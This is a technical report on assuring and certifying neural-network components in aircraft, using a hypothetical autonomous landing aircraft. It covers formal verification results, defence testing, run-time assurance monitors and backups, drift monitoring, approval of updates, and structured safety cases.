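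| Problem set | Size of network | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 adjustable values | 186 of 186 solved |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 solved |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 proved |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Counterexamples for 36 of 45, none proved |

VGG-16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, so the result shows that size alone no longer prevents verification. However, the properties were much narrower, covering small changes to between one and all 150,528 of the values in a particular image. The traffic sign networks classified 82% to 96% of German test images correctly, but small changes to the images could still change most of the classifications that the tools examined. High accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

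The tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An authority would need a reason to trust such a tool before accepting its proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check, so that the authority would not have to trust the tool that produced them.

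Many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Rounding errors could push y below the threshold of 0.5 if the proven minimum is only 0.50001, whereas a proven minimum of 0.8 leaves plenty of room.

### Why robustness does not show that the function is correct

Most proofs about image networks are proofs of robustness, meaning that no change below a certain size to a given image alters the network's answer. They don't show that the answer is correct, and a network that answered "clear" to every image would be perfectly robust. If a network classifies an image of a snow-covered truck as "clear", a proof of robustness around that image shows only that the network will also classify slightly altered versions of it as "clear".

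The regions are also very small. A typical limit is 2/255, so each colour value in the image can change by less than 1% of its full range. Fresh snow on a truck changes many values by far more. Proofs around 10,000 test images leave almost all possible images unexamined, including nearly all the images the aircraft will record.

A developer who wants guarantees over larger regions might have to accept more ordinary mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that researchers trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, using methods meant to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 2/255, one design classified 84% of the test images correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer was both correct and robust for 66%. With a limit of 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

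The deeper problem is that nobody can write "there is a truck on the landing area" as a condition on a million pixels. The ACAS Xu properties were useful because each input had a physical meaning. The inputs to the Collins networks do too, so engineers can require the estimated life of a part to fall as its sensor readings worsen, which is a condition stated directly on the network's inputs and output.

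Researchers have tried to give image networks such inputs by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one competition problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems of this type. The same approach could let the landing developer prove something about trucks anywhere on the landing area. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so the developer would have to validate the generator much as they would a simulator.

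Kroll and Berzins note that engineers can sometimes prove that anything a system does within certain bounds will be safe, but that such a proof depends on the choice of bounds, the meaning of "safe", and assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. Agogino and colleagues treat formal methods as one part of the evidence for certification, alongside coverage and traceability, which seems right. Proofs could establish whether the landing network meets a few precise requirements and reveal fragile answers, but trials would have to show that it recognises trucks.

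### What defence testers propose

The US Air Force traditionally tests equipment in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether the equipment is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications, and operational testing then checks whether representative users can carry out the mission with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies concluded that this division had worked well for 70 years but fails for AI. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and sustaining AI, and quoted a speaker who said its testers were "not classically trained" for this work.

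The National Academies are certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions missing from their training data. They therefore want testing to continue in operation, with aircraft recording sensor data in a form suitable for retraining. They note that units near the front may lack the bandwidth to send those data home. Their argument does not depend on the supplier, although their diagrams of the process come from Nvidia, which sells much of the computing equipment it requires. A harder problem is that each version of a network will accumulate fewer trials if the Air Force updates it more often.

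Kroll and Berzins examined which software analysis, simulation and mathematical methods the Navy could use, and whether those methods would give correct results. They found that the methods can support decisions about risk, but that there is still no explicit specification to test against. They described the arguments for confidence in AI systems at that time as ad hoc.

The current Department of Defense manual is more specific about data. It requires an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with their own sets. The test set must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs and include cases unlike the training data. Keeping it hidden makes it harder for a developer to tune a network to the test. The manual also requires the set to grow over time, which is sensible because the protection weakens if testers report detailed results and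 the developer retrains until the network passes.

The manual also requires testers to:

- define what counts as an adequate test, for example by measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how well they represent the operating environment
- evaluate the network as part of the whole system, including its users and any effects of converting it to run on other hardware
- attack the system, for example by manipulating its data or trying to deceive it
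- obtain access to the training data, the model and the training methods, which the programme has to secure through its contracts.

It leaves the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate to each programme. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. The main guidebook here is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and the department completed another for autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). However, the department's office responsible for developmental testing acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods are still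 emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

CNAS (2025), a US think tank, warns that technical measures of a component may not directly reflect how well the system performs in operation. It also recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, since a failure may cost money without endangering a crew. The developer of the landing aircraft could then let it descend towards a foam truck hundreds of times on an empty test range, in snow and at dusk, and accept losing an aircraft or two in order to find misses that no simulator had predicted.

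## Limiting, monitoring and updating the system in service

The landing network will still give some wrong answers in service, however many trials the developer runs. Run-time assurance can limit the harm by having a simpler, separately assured mechanism monitor the complex component and restrict or replace its output. The developer then has to show that this mechanism works, which conventional methods can do, but no longer has to show that the network never makes a dangerous mistake.

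### A monitor, a backup and a switch

The published practice for aircraft is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. ASTM, a standards organisation, had uncrewed aircraft in mind but allows for wider use. It divides the system into five parts:

- The complex function is any component that has not gone through accepted design assurance, such as the landing network.
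- The input manager checks sensor data before the other safety parts use them. It might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the component, or of the whole aircraft, with set limits.
- The recovery function is the backup, such as a climb at full power.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 design in which a simple, dependable controller protects a high-performance one. They add that the protective parts need the assurance level that the function would have needed. If the landing function would have needed level B, its monitor, switch and backup need level B too. But engineers can write those parts as ordinary software, with traceable requirements and meaningful coverage.

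The US Air Force already uses such a system on its F-16s, where the pilot is the unassured component. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls up and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. The developer of the landing aircraft does not have to predict why the network might descend too far, just as the F-16 system's designers did not have to predict why a pilot might become disoriented.

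In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety should not be the primary system. For the landing aircraft, the reason is that climbing away is usually safe but never gets the aircraft onto the ground. It is harder to answer the FAA's other questions, which are whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup. The FAA listed run-time assurance as a research topic, so a developer who follows F3269 should still agree with the authority that following it is enough. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns the service's programme offices that they may need special architectures and tailored methods of compliance, and advises them to consult its airworthiness specialists early.

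### Calculating the trigger height

ASTM distinguishes two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, called the predefined bound, and if it does, the run-time assurance has failed. If it crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, the backup takes control. The gap between the two must be wide enough for the backup to keep the aircraft within the outer limit.

Let R be the set of states, such as combinations of height and descent rate, from which the backup can keep the aircraft within the outer bound. The backup must take effect while the aircraft is still in R. Since detection and switching take time, the monitor must trigger early enough that the network cannot take the aircraft out of R in the meantime.

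Suppose tall trees surround the landing area, so the aircraft must stay at least 30 m above the ground until it has passed them. It is descending at v = 6 m/s when it crosses the trigger height. The delays are:

- 0.2 seconds for the altimeter to produce a reading
- 0.5 seconds for the monitor to collect five consecutive low readings
- 0.1 seconds to switch
- 0.7 seconds for the engine to respond

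In the total delay of t = 1.5 seconds, the aircraft descends vt = 9 m. The backup then accelerates it upwards at a = 3 m/s², which stops the descent after another v²/(2a) = 6 m. The altimeter may also read up to 2 m too high. The trigger height is therefore:

H = 30 + 2 + vt + v²/(2a) = 30 + 2 + 9 + 6 = 47 m

| Descent rate | Lost during the delay | Lost while stopping | Trigger height |
|---|---|---|---|
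| 2 m/s | 3 m | 0.7 m | 35.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 6 m | 2.7 m | 40.7 m |
| 6 m/s | 9 m | 6 m | 47 m |
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 10.7 m | 54.7 m |

The stopping distance grows with the square of the descent rate. With a fixed trigger at 47 m, an aircraft descending at 8 m/s could sink to about 22 m, well into the trees. ASTM allows thresholds that change during flight, so the monitor can recalculate the trigger height H from the current descent rate.

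Even this formula can set the trigger too low, because it assumes a steady descent until the backup takes effect. Suppose the network pushes the nose down and accelerates the aircraft downwards at 2 m/s² throughout the 1.5-second delay. The aircraft loses 11.25 m and reaches a descent rate of 9 m/s, and stopping the descent takes another 13.5 m. This raises the trigger height from 47 m to almost 57 m. The developer can accept the higher trigger or restrict how sharply the network may steer downwards. ASTM requires designers to quantify all such timing effects, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

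### What the monitor and backup cannot cover

Run-time assurance works only where the system has both a monitor that can detect the problem and a backup that can deal with it. ASTM writes this as an intersection of two sets of operating conditions:

covered conditions = (conditions in which some backup works) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor works)

The designer must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within this set. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must either close any gap with a new monitor or backup, or prohibit operation in it.

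The first gap is any hazard that the monitor does not measure. The height monitor keeps the aircraft out of the trees but does not detect a truck on the landing area. The XQ-58A's limiters had a similar weakness, because they checked each command separately from earlier ones. A truck monitor needs its own way to detect trucks, such as the laser scanner. If the developer used a second neural network for this, the monitor would need the same assurance that the first network lacks.

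The last part of the landing also has no safe fallback. With the same delays for sensing, confirming and switching, the scanner takes 0.8 seconds to order a waveoff. The aircraft descends 1.6 m in that time at 2 m/s, and the flight software ignores waveoffs below 10 m. The scanner can therefore help only if the truck appears while the aircraft is above 11.6 m. This limit is lower than the operator's 16 m, but it leaves almost six seconds of every landing without protection. An assessor should not treat the function as semi-autonomous in those seconds, and the developer needs another way to keep vehicles out, such as a locked gate.

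The backup can also cause a hazard by climbing away when the fuel is too low for another approach (UCA-2 in the hazard analysis). The developer could add a second backup that lands on the empty emergency strip. ASTM requires a priority scheme when there is more than one backup, and the scheme could select the one with the lowest risk. Sometimes the lowest-risk backup sacrifices the aircraft. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone design that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it away from people.

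False alarms are a further problem. Suppose the monitor takes ten readings a second and one in a million is falsely low. A 20-minute flight has 12,000 readings, so a monitor that acted on a single reading would interrupt about 1.2% of flights unnecessarily. Each interruption uses fuel and brings the aircraft closer to H-1. Waiting for five readings almost eliminates false alarms from isolated errors, but it adds 0.4 seconds, or 2.4 m at 6 m/s, to the trigger height. Waiting does not help if the altimeter keeps measuring treetops instead of the ground. ASTM recommends that the specification state an acceptable false alarm rate.

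The designer should also prevent rapid switching between the network and the backup. For example, the monitor might switch to the backup at 47 m but switch back to the network only above 60 m. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. If the network triggers the backup on one approach in ten, the protection may work each time, but the aircraft depends on it far more often than the safety assessment assumed.

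### Monitoring a learned component

The weights of learned AI stay fixed in service, but the aircraft's surroundings change. The owner of a landing area might repaint it or start parking a new kind of vehicle there. Engineers call such a change in the inputs "data drift". They use "concept drift" when the right answer for a given input changes, for example because a new rule makes bicycles count as obstacles. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper that reviewed the aviation roadmaps and standards, recommends continuous checks for both, but finds the practical guidance for the in-service phase vague or dependent on processes that developers and operators devise themselves.

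The simplest check is whether the aircraft is inside its operational design domain. If the developer has excluded snow and fog, the aircraft needs a reliable way to recognise them, or someone at the site has to report them. The check should happen before the approach, while the aircraft still has enough height and fuel to go elsewhere.

A check on each input separately would miss unusual combinations. Suppose sideslip and crosswind usually rise together in the training data, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two values, measured in standard deviations from their averages. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, called the Mahalanobis distance d, is:

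d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

If both values are 1.5 above average, d is about 1.5, which is ordinary. If sideslip is 1.5 above and crosswind 1.5 below, d is about 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own. This second case is the high sideslip and light wind from Scenario 1, so the check could have warned the operator. Images are harder to check. The developer can calculate a similar distance from brightness, contrast or the activity of the network's hidden units, but an image of a white truck on snow might have ordinary values for all of these. A small distance means only that the input resembles the training data, so the network's answer could still be wrong.

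Monitoring also has to detect whether the network is getting worse, and counting accidents is too slow. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 landings a day and a vehicle is present at one of them. A network that misses 1 vehicle in 200 will miss one about every 200 days. If drift doubles the miss rate, it will miss one about every 100 days, and the change could take years to notice. The developer needs more frequent signals, such as disagreements between the network and the scanner, activations of the backup and warnings about unusual inputs. These signals will not reveal a truck that both the network and the scanner missed, so people should also review a random sample of ordinary landings.

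In the Army, the command that receives the system would have to collect and act on this information. Mutuel also expects the command to support a closed loop, in which reports from service feed back into the assessment of risk. This makes sense because only the unit knows that it has moved from a coastal site to a snowy one. But the unit will rarely know what was in the training data, and Mutuel does not set out a procedure. For the command to be able to do this job with the landing aircraft, the release should give the unit a short list of permitted conditions, a contact at the developer and a rule for when to stop flying.

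### Assuring each new release

Monitoring will eventually reveal something to fix, and the FAA points out that in-service data can show how urgent the correction is. Since each new version needs its own assurance, the agency wants methods to include proportionate ways of handling revisions, but it does not describe any.

Repeating every test after each update would be slow and expensive. In the earlier calculation, the developer needed 2,995 failure-free landings to claim at most one dangerous failure in 1,000. Monthly updates would therefore require 35,940 landings a year. One aircraft making a test landing every 15 minutes for eight hours a day would complete 32 a day and take 94 days to test each release. At an assumed $200 per landing, testing would cost about $600,000 per release, or $7.2 million a year.

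Frequent retesting also increases the chance that an inadequate network will eventually pass. A network with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 landings has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the developer submits 12 such networks in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The authority should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

If only the weights have changed, the developer does not have to examine the onboard computer or the arithmetic software again. The evidence for the monitor and backup also remains valid, provided that the new network stays within the limits assumed when the trigger height was set. ASTM presents this as a benefit of its architecture, which should let developers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the certification. Formal proofs about the old weights do not apply to the new ones, but a computer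 may be able to repeat them in minutes.

The developer can also reuse evidence from old landings by running the new network on recorded approaches. If it would have given the same command at every moment, the landing would have gone the same way. Let p_old and p_new be the failure rates of the two versions, and d the chance that they differ on an approach. The new version can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two differ, so:

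p_new ≤ p_old + d

Suppose the two versions agree on all of 30,000 independent, representative approaches, about a month of flying for the fleet. Then the rate at which they disagree, d, is at most 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the old version's limit was 1 in 1,000, the new version's can be set at 1.1 in 1,000 without new landings, with at least 90% confidence that both the old limit and the bound on d hold.

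An update is meant to change some answers. If the old and new versions differ on 60 approaches, people can examine all 60 and count against the new version only those where it does worse. An update meant to improve detection of trucks on snow still needs new trials with trucks on snow, because the old recordings contain few of them.

However, small losses can accumulate. If each monthly version is compared only with the one before, the limit could rise by 0.1 in 1,000 every month and reach 2.2 in 1,000 after a year. Comparing every version with the last fully tested one is safer.

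### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can already approve some updates before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a December 2024 version.

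A plan has three parts. The right-hand column below imagines one for the landing network:

| Part of the plan | Content | Possible entry for the landing network |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain on new images from approved sites, with the same inputs, outputs and operational design domain |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and introduce them | Miss at most 0.5% of vehicles in every listed condition, on a test set that the developers have never used |
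| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Check whether better results on snow make results on wet surfaces worse |

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) states that the changes must be specific and verifiable and must stay within the device's intended use. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. Retraining the landing network on more images of wet surfaces could fit these rules, but extending its use to fog would not if the approved domain excluded fog.

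The FDA also guards against the gradual decline described above. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. In a new submission of this kind, the manufacturer must compare its device with the existing one as it was before any changes under a plan (RAPS, 2024). The changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Changing the plan itself also requires a submission.

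The plans are optional, and FDA reviewers decide whether the proposed changes are suitable. Authorisation depends on an acceptance test that is written before the updated version exists but must still be adequate for it. This is reasonable when an update adds more data of a familiar kind, but the test will not detect a new weakness that nobody anticipated. If the test is poor, every update that passes it would still enter service without further FDA review. Aviation could adopt the approach for less critical functions first, with periodic full retesting.

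Generative AI makes this approach harder to apply, because a device may depend on another company's large model that changes without the manufacturer's involvement. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, which sets no policy and is open for comment until 19 October. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would be a bad exchange for a landing aircraft, because the first sign of a problem could be a collision.

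### Systems that keep learning

Learning AI has no fixed version to test, and the FAA still treats it as a research topic that may need recurrent certification. Periodic certification alone would leave long gaps between checks. If the landing network adjusted its weights after each of ten landings a day, a check every six months would cover only one of about 1,800 versions.

One proposal is to let the component learn freely but limit what it can do. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example that an FAA software specialist contributed to the ASTM standard, in which an autopilot learns to fly better while in use. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional backup takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both. They also describe an experimental aircraft whose neural network learned the difference between the designers' model of the aircraft and its real behaviour, with a human safety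 pilot as the backup. This approach is attractive because the monitor and backup do not depend on the network's weights, so the evidence for them remains valid as the network learns.

This approach suits flight control, where a monitor can measure height, speed and attitude, but it does much less for recognising trucks. If a network's weights drifted from those of network P to those of network Q, the aircraft would still fly at a safe height all the way to the cold truck, so a height monitor would not detect the change. The uncrewed aircraft also lacks the pilot who is the last backup in both examples.

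Engineers could instead bound the weights themselves. Network P computes y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃, and the earlier proof showed that y stays above 0.5 whenever the daylight signal is strong. Suppose learning may move each of the three output weights by up to 0.2. Repeating the proof for the worst permitted weights gives:

- If h₃ is zero, y is at least 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72.
- If h₃ is above zero, y is lowest when all three hidden units equal 0.5, which gives (1.8 + 1.8 − 2.2) × 0.5 = 0.7.

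The network therefore outputs "blocked" for every strong daylight signal, whatever it learns within these limits. If the weights could move by more than a third, the guarantee would fail. The guarantee covers every future version, but the limits prevent the network from learning anything that requires a larger change. It also applies only to properties that engineers can write as a formula, and they cannot yet write one for a truck in a photograph.

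A more practical compromise is to let the aircraft learn without using the result immediately. A copy of the network would train on each day's landings while the approved version stayed in service, and the copy would replace it only after passing a fixed set of tests. This in effect turns learning AI back into learned AI with very frequent releases. The FDA's approach allows something similar, since a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, according to National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long Anticipated Guidance*. But Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were all "locked" when that version of the guidance appeared in December 2024, so there was little experience to draw on. For the landing aircraft, every round of tests would also have to include trucks on snow, because a copy that had trained all summer could otherwise pass and then fail in the first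 week of winter.

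## Building the safety case and deciding whether to accept the risk

The developer of the landing aircraft now has a hazard analysis, training records, trial results and a laser scanner that can override the network. Someone still has to decide whether these are enough. An accepted standard would supply most of the reasoning for that decision. Without one, the developer has to write out the reasoning and defend it, usually as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

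### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five kinds of content:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misses at most 1 vehicle in 200".
- Evidence is a fact that someone can check, such as the record of 598 staged approaches without a miss.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it consists of the statistical calculation and the reasons for treating the approaches as independent.
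- The context fixes what the claim is about, including the version of the network, the site and the weather.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for example that the staged trucks resemble the trucks in service.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If the case is only a folder of test reports, each reader has to guess what the reports are supposed to prove.

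### A compact case for the landing aircraft

The following example uses invented figures and covers only the risk of landing on a vehicle. A full case would need similar branches for low fuel, obstacles and people on foot. The main claim is that the aircraft will land on a vehicle on at most 1 approach in 10 million. The claim applies to one fenced site, by day or at dusk, without snow or fog, and to one frozen version of the network. A vehicle is on the landing area on 1 approach in 1,000.

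| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Every command that could cause a landing on a vehicle has a requirement and a test | The STPA, and a report from a second team that looked for omissions | The two teams thought of every important situation |
| Training | The data cover all the conditions in which the aircraft may land | The table of covered combinations, label checks, and records that link the weights to the dataset | Light, surface, weather and type of vehicle are the variables that matter |
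| Test results | The network misses at most 1 vehicle in 200 | 598 staged approaches without a miss | The staged vehicles and weather resemble those in service |
| Run-time limits | The scanner misses at most 1 vehicle in 100, and a locked gate keeps vehicles out once it is too late for a waveoff | 299 separate staged approaches without a miss, and tests of the gate | The scanner and the network miss different vehicles |

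A vehicle is present on 1 approach in 1,000, the network misses 1 in 200 of those vehicles, and the scanner misses 1 in 100 of those the network misses. Multiplying these rates gives an undetected vehicle on 1 approach in 20 million, which is half the permitted rate. The other half is left for causes outside the calculation, such as an operator who forces a landing when a vehicle is present (UCA-6). Each test result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

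The training claim gives a reason to expect that the trial results will hold for trucks and lighting conditions the trials did not include, but it is not part of the calculation.

### An objection and its repair

A reviewer asks whether anything could impair the camera and the scanner at the same time. Heavy rain could, because it blurs images and scatters laser pulses. Suppose a tenth of approaches take place in heavy rain, when the network misses 4% of vehicles and the scanner misses 8%. Rain then adds 0.4 percentage points to the network's overall miss rate and 0.8 to the scanner's, so both can still meet their limits of 0.5% and 1%. But the probability that both miss the same vehicle is 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the original argument. The aircraft could therefore land on a vehicle on 1 approach in 3.1 million, so the main claim no longer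 holds.

The trials could have missed this, because only 20 of the network's 598 approaches and 10 of the scanner's 299 took place in rain. The objection undermines the inference from the test records to the main claim, even if the records are accurate. Engineers call such an objection a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for recording defeaters and describes two workshops on them with staff from the UK Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

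Rewording the assumption to say that the misses are "largely independent" would repair nothing. The developer could test both sensors together, but would need about 30,000 staged approaches without a joint miss to show a rate of 1 in 10,000, the highest that the main claim allows. It is cheaper to forbid landings in rain. That change affects every branch of the case:

- **Hazards:** Rain may start while the aircraft is in the air. It now needs enough fuel to reach a dry site, and someone has to report rain before the approach begins.
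- **Training:** The one combination that the data did not cover, a truck on a wet surface in rain at dusk, is now outside the permitted conditions.
- **Test results:** The 578 dry approaches support a limit of only 1 in 193, so the developer has to fly 20 more.
- **Run-time limits:** The scanner needs 10 more dry approaches. The case still assumes that its misses are independent of the network's in dry weather, and whoever accepts the risk should know this.

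### What the published frameworks require

Four published documents could help the developer structure such a case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method from the University of York for a single machine-learning component. UL 4600, a US standard that came out of work on self-driving cars, covers a whole autonomous product. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the US Department of Defense. It comes from staff at the department's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that the ministry's own staff must follow.

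| Framework | What the developer or project must produce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Six linked arguments about the component, from its scope to its deployment, with evidence for each | Whether the safety requirements for the whole system are right |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the product, and indicators that show in service whether its claims still hold | Pass or fail limits for performance |
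| US defence framework | A plan, a set of claims, and a case that the stakeholders have accepted | Criteria, methods and roles |
| JSP 936 | Named responsible people, evidence in proportion to the risk, and approval at the right level | A scale for how dependable a system is |

AMLAS gives the most help with the network. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a reusable outline that the developer fills in. One stage translates requirements for the system into requirements that a model can meet. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 m from a crossing. For the model, this means that the boxes it draws around people may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. AMLAS assumes that the system requirements are correct, so the developer has to justify them in a wider safety case. For the landing aircraft,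 AMLAS would cover the training and test claims but not the scanner or the gate.

Applying AMLAS takes considerable work even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it for networks that learn by trial and error, replacing the fixed datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan from an independent team.

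UL 4600 puts more weight on what happens after release. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) lists the standard's topics, including risk assessment, interaction with people and road users, engineering processes and dependability. The standard pairs the safety case with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when the system no longer meets the claims in the case. For the landing aircraft, a useful indicator would be how often vehicles appear on the landing area. If that rose from 1 approach in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the calculated risk would reach the limit of 1 in 10 million, even though the aircraft had not changed.

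Kapusta and colleagues want to combine reviews that separate offices now carry out. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability, which can leave nobody checking whether a doctored sensor input could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The developer would first define the claims and how people will review them, then test and improve the system until the stakeholders accept the case, and afterwards monitor and reassess it. The main claim covers effectiveness as well as risk.

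Kapusta and colleagues expect that clear and consistent requirements will speed up fielding. However, under the framework, each developer and its stakeholders must still decide how much evidence is enough, which is the hardest question. Kapusta and colleagues accept that programmes need more detail to apply the framework, and they report no trial of it.

JSP 936 has more force. Its "must" clauses require the chain of command to name a person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Teams must show that the system meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, and must include AI-specific risks in the wider safety case. Suppliers must argue convincingly that any third-party software they use has not undermined confidence in the result. The UK Ministry of Defence forbids the use of AI where imprecise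 requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour leave too much doubt.

The ministry admits in its covering note that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The directive also allows developers to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. The landing developer could argue that the network misses no more vehicles than a human pilot, but only if someone has measured how many vehicles pilots miss.

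### Who accepts the remaining risk

In US defence, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Department of Defense instructions have traditionally let the programme manager accept low and medium risks, but reserved serious risks for a programme executive officer and high risks for the service's acquisition chief. Under MIL-STD-882E, a user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

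The lack of suitable assurance tasks for trained models can send a risk decision to a more senior official. If the programme has to record a high risk for the landing function for this reason, the acquisition chief may have to decide whether to accept it, even though the aircraft is small.

A probability per approach tells such an official very little. For a fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day, the figures in the example become:

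| Version of the case | Average time between landings on a vehicle |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 200 days |
| Network and scanner, if their misses are independent | 55 years |
| Network and scanner, with landings in rain | Between 8 and 9 years |

These times show what depends on assuming independence. An Army official could use the same table when considering the safety certificate for materiel release.

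In the UK, the level of approval depends on a rating of ethical risk, which includes physical harm. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, while critical ones go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating describes the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. An optimistic claim about the scanner could therefore lower both the rating and the seniority of the person who examines it, so reviewers should test that claim before they agree the rating.

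Each major organisation in the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This officer ensures that suitable assurance is in place, but under the directive, the owners of each risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. Suppliers do not have to appoint such an officer. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a ministry handbook that sets out what evidence development teams should provide and when they should refer a problem upwards.

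In civil aviation, the FAA decides whether the applicant has met the safety requirements, rather than accepting a risk on behalf of its own forces. For a novel feature, FAA staff and the applicant settle the terms in an issue paper, which records the question, both positions and the conclusion. The paper applies to that project, so another applicant cannot simply rely on it.

The FAA is also studying an approach closer to a safety case, with NASA and industry. Instead of completing a fixed list of tasks, an applicant would argue that the system has three "overarching properties":

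- Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- Correctness means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. If a network ignores white trucks, nobody can identify the weights responsible, let alone remove them.

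### What to agree with the authority, and when

The FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. That is good advice whether or not the statement appears, since Collins Aerospace needed more than a year to agree terms for a function of low criticality. The landing developer could divide the discussion into four stages:

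| Stage | What to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the design | The use of a trained component, its intended function and permitted conditions, the severity of an error, and the acceptable risk | At most 1 landing on a vehicle in 10 million approaches |
| Before collecting data and flying trials | The evidence for each claim, the independence of the test data, the credit for simulation, and the number of misses allowed | 598 approaches with no misses |
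| Before submitting the case | The version that the evidence covers, the reviewers, and how they will record and close objections | An outside specialist examines whether the two sensors share weaknesses |
| Before entering service | The indicators, the person who can stop operations, and the updates that need new approval | Landings stop if vehicles appear on more than 1 approach in 500 |

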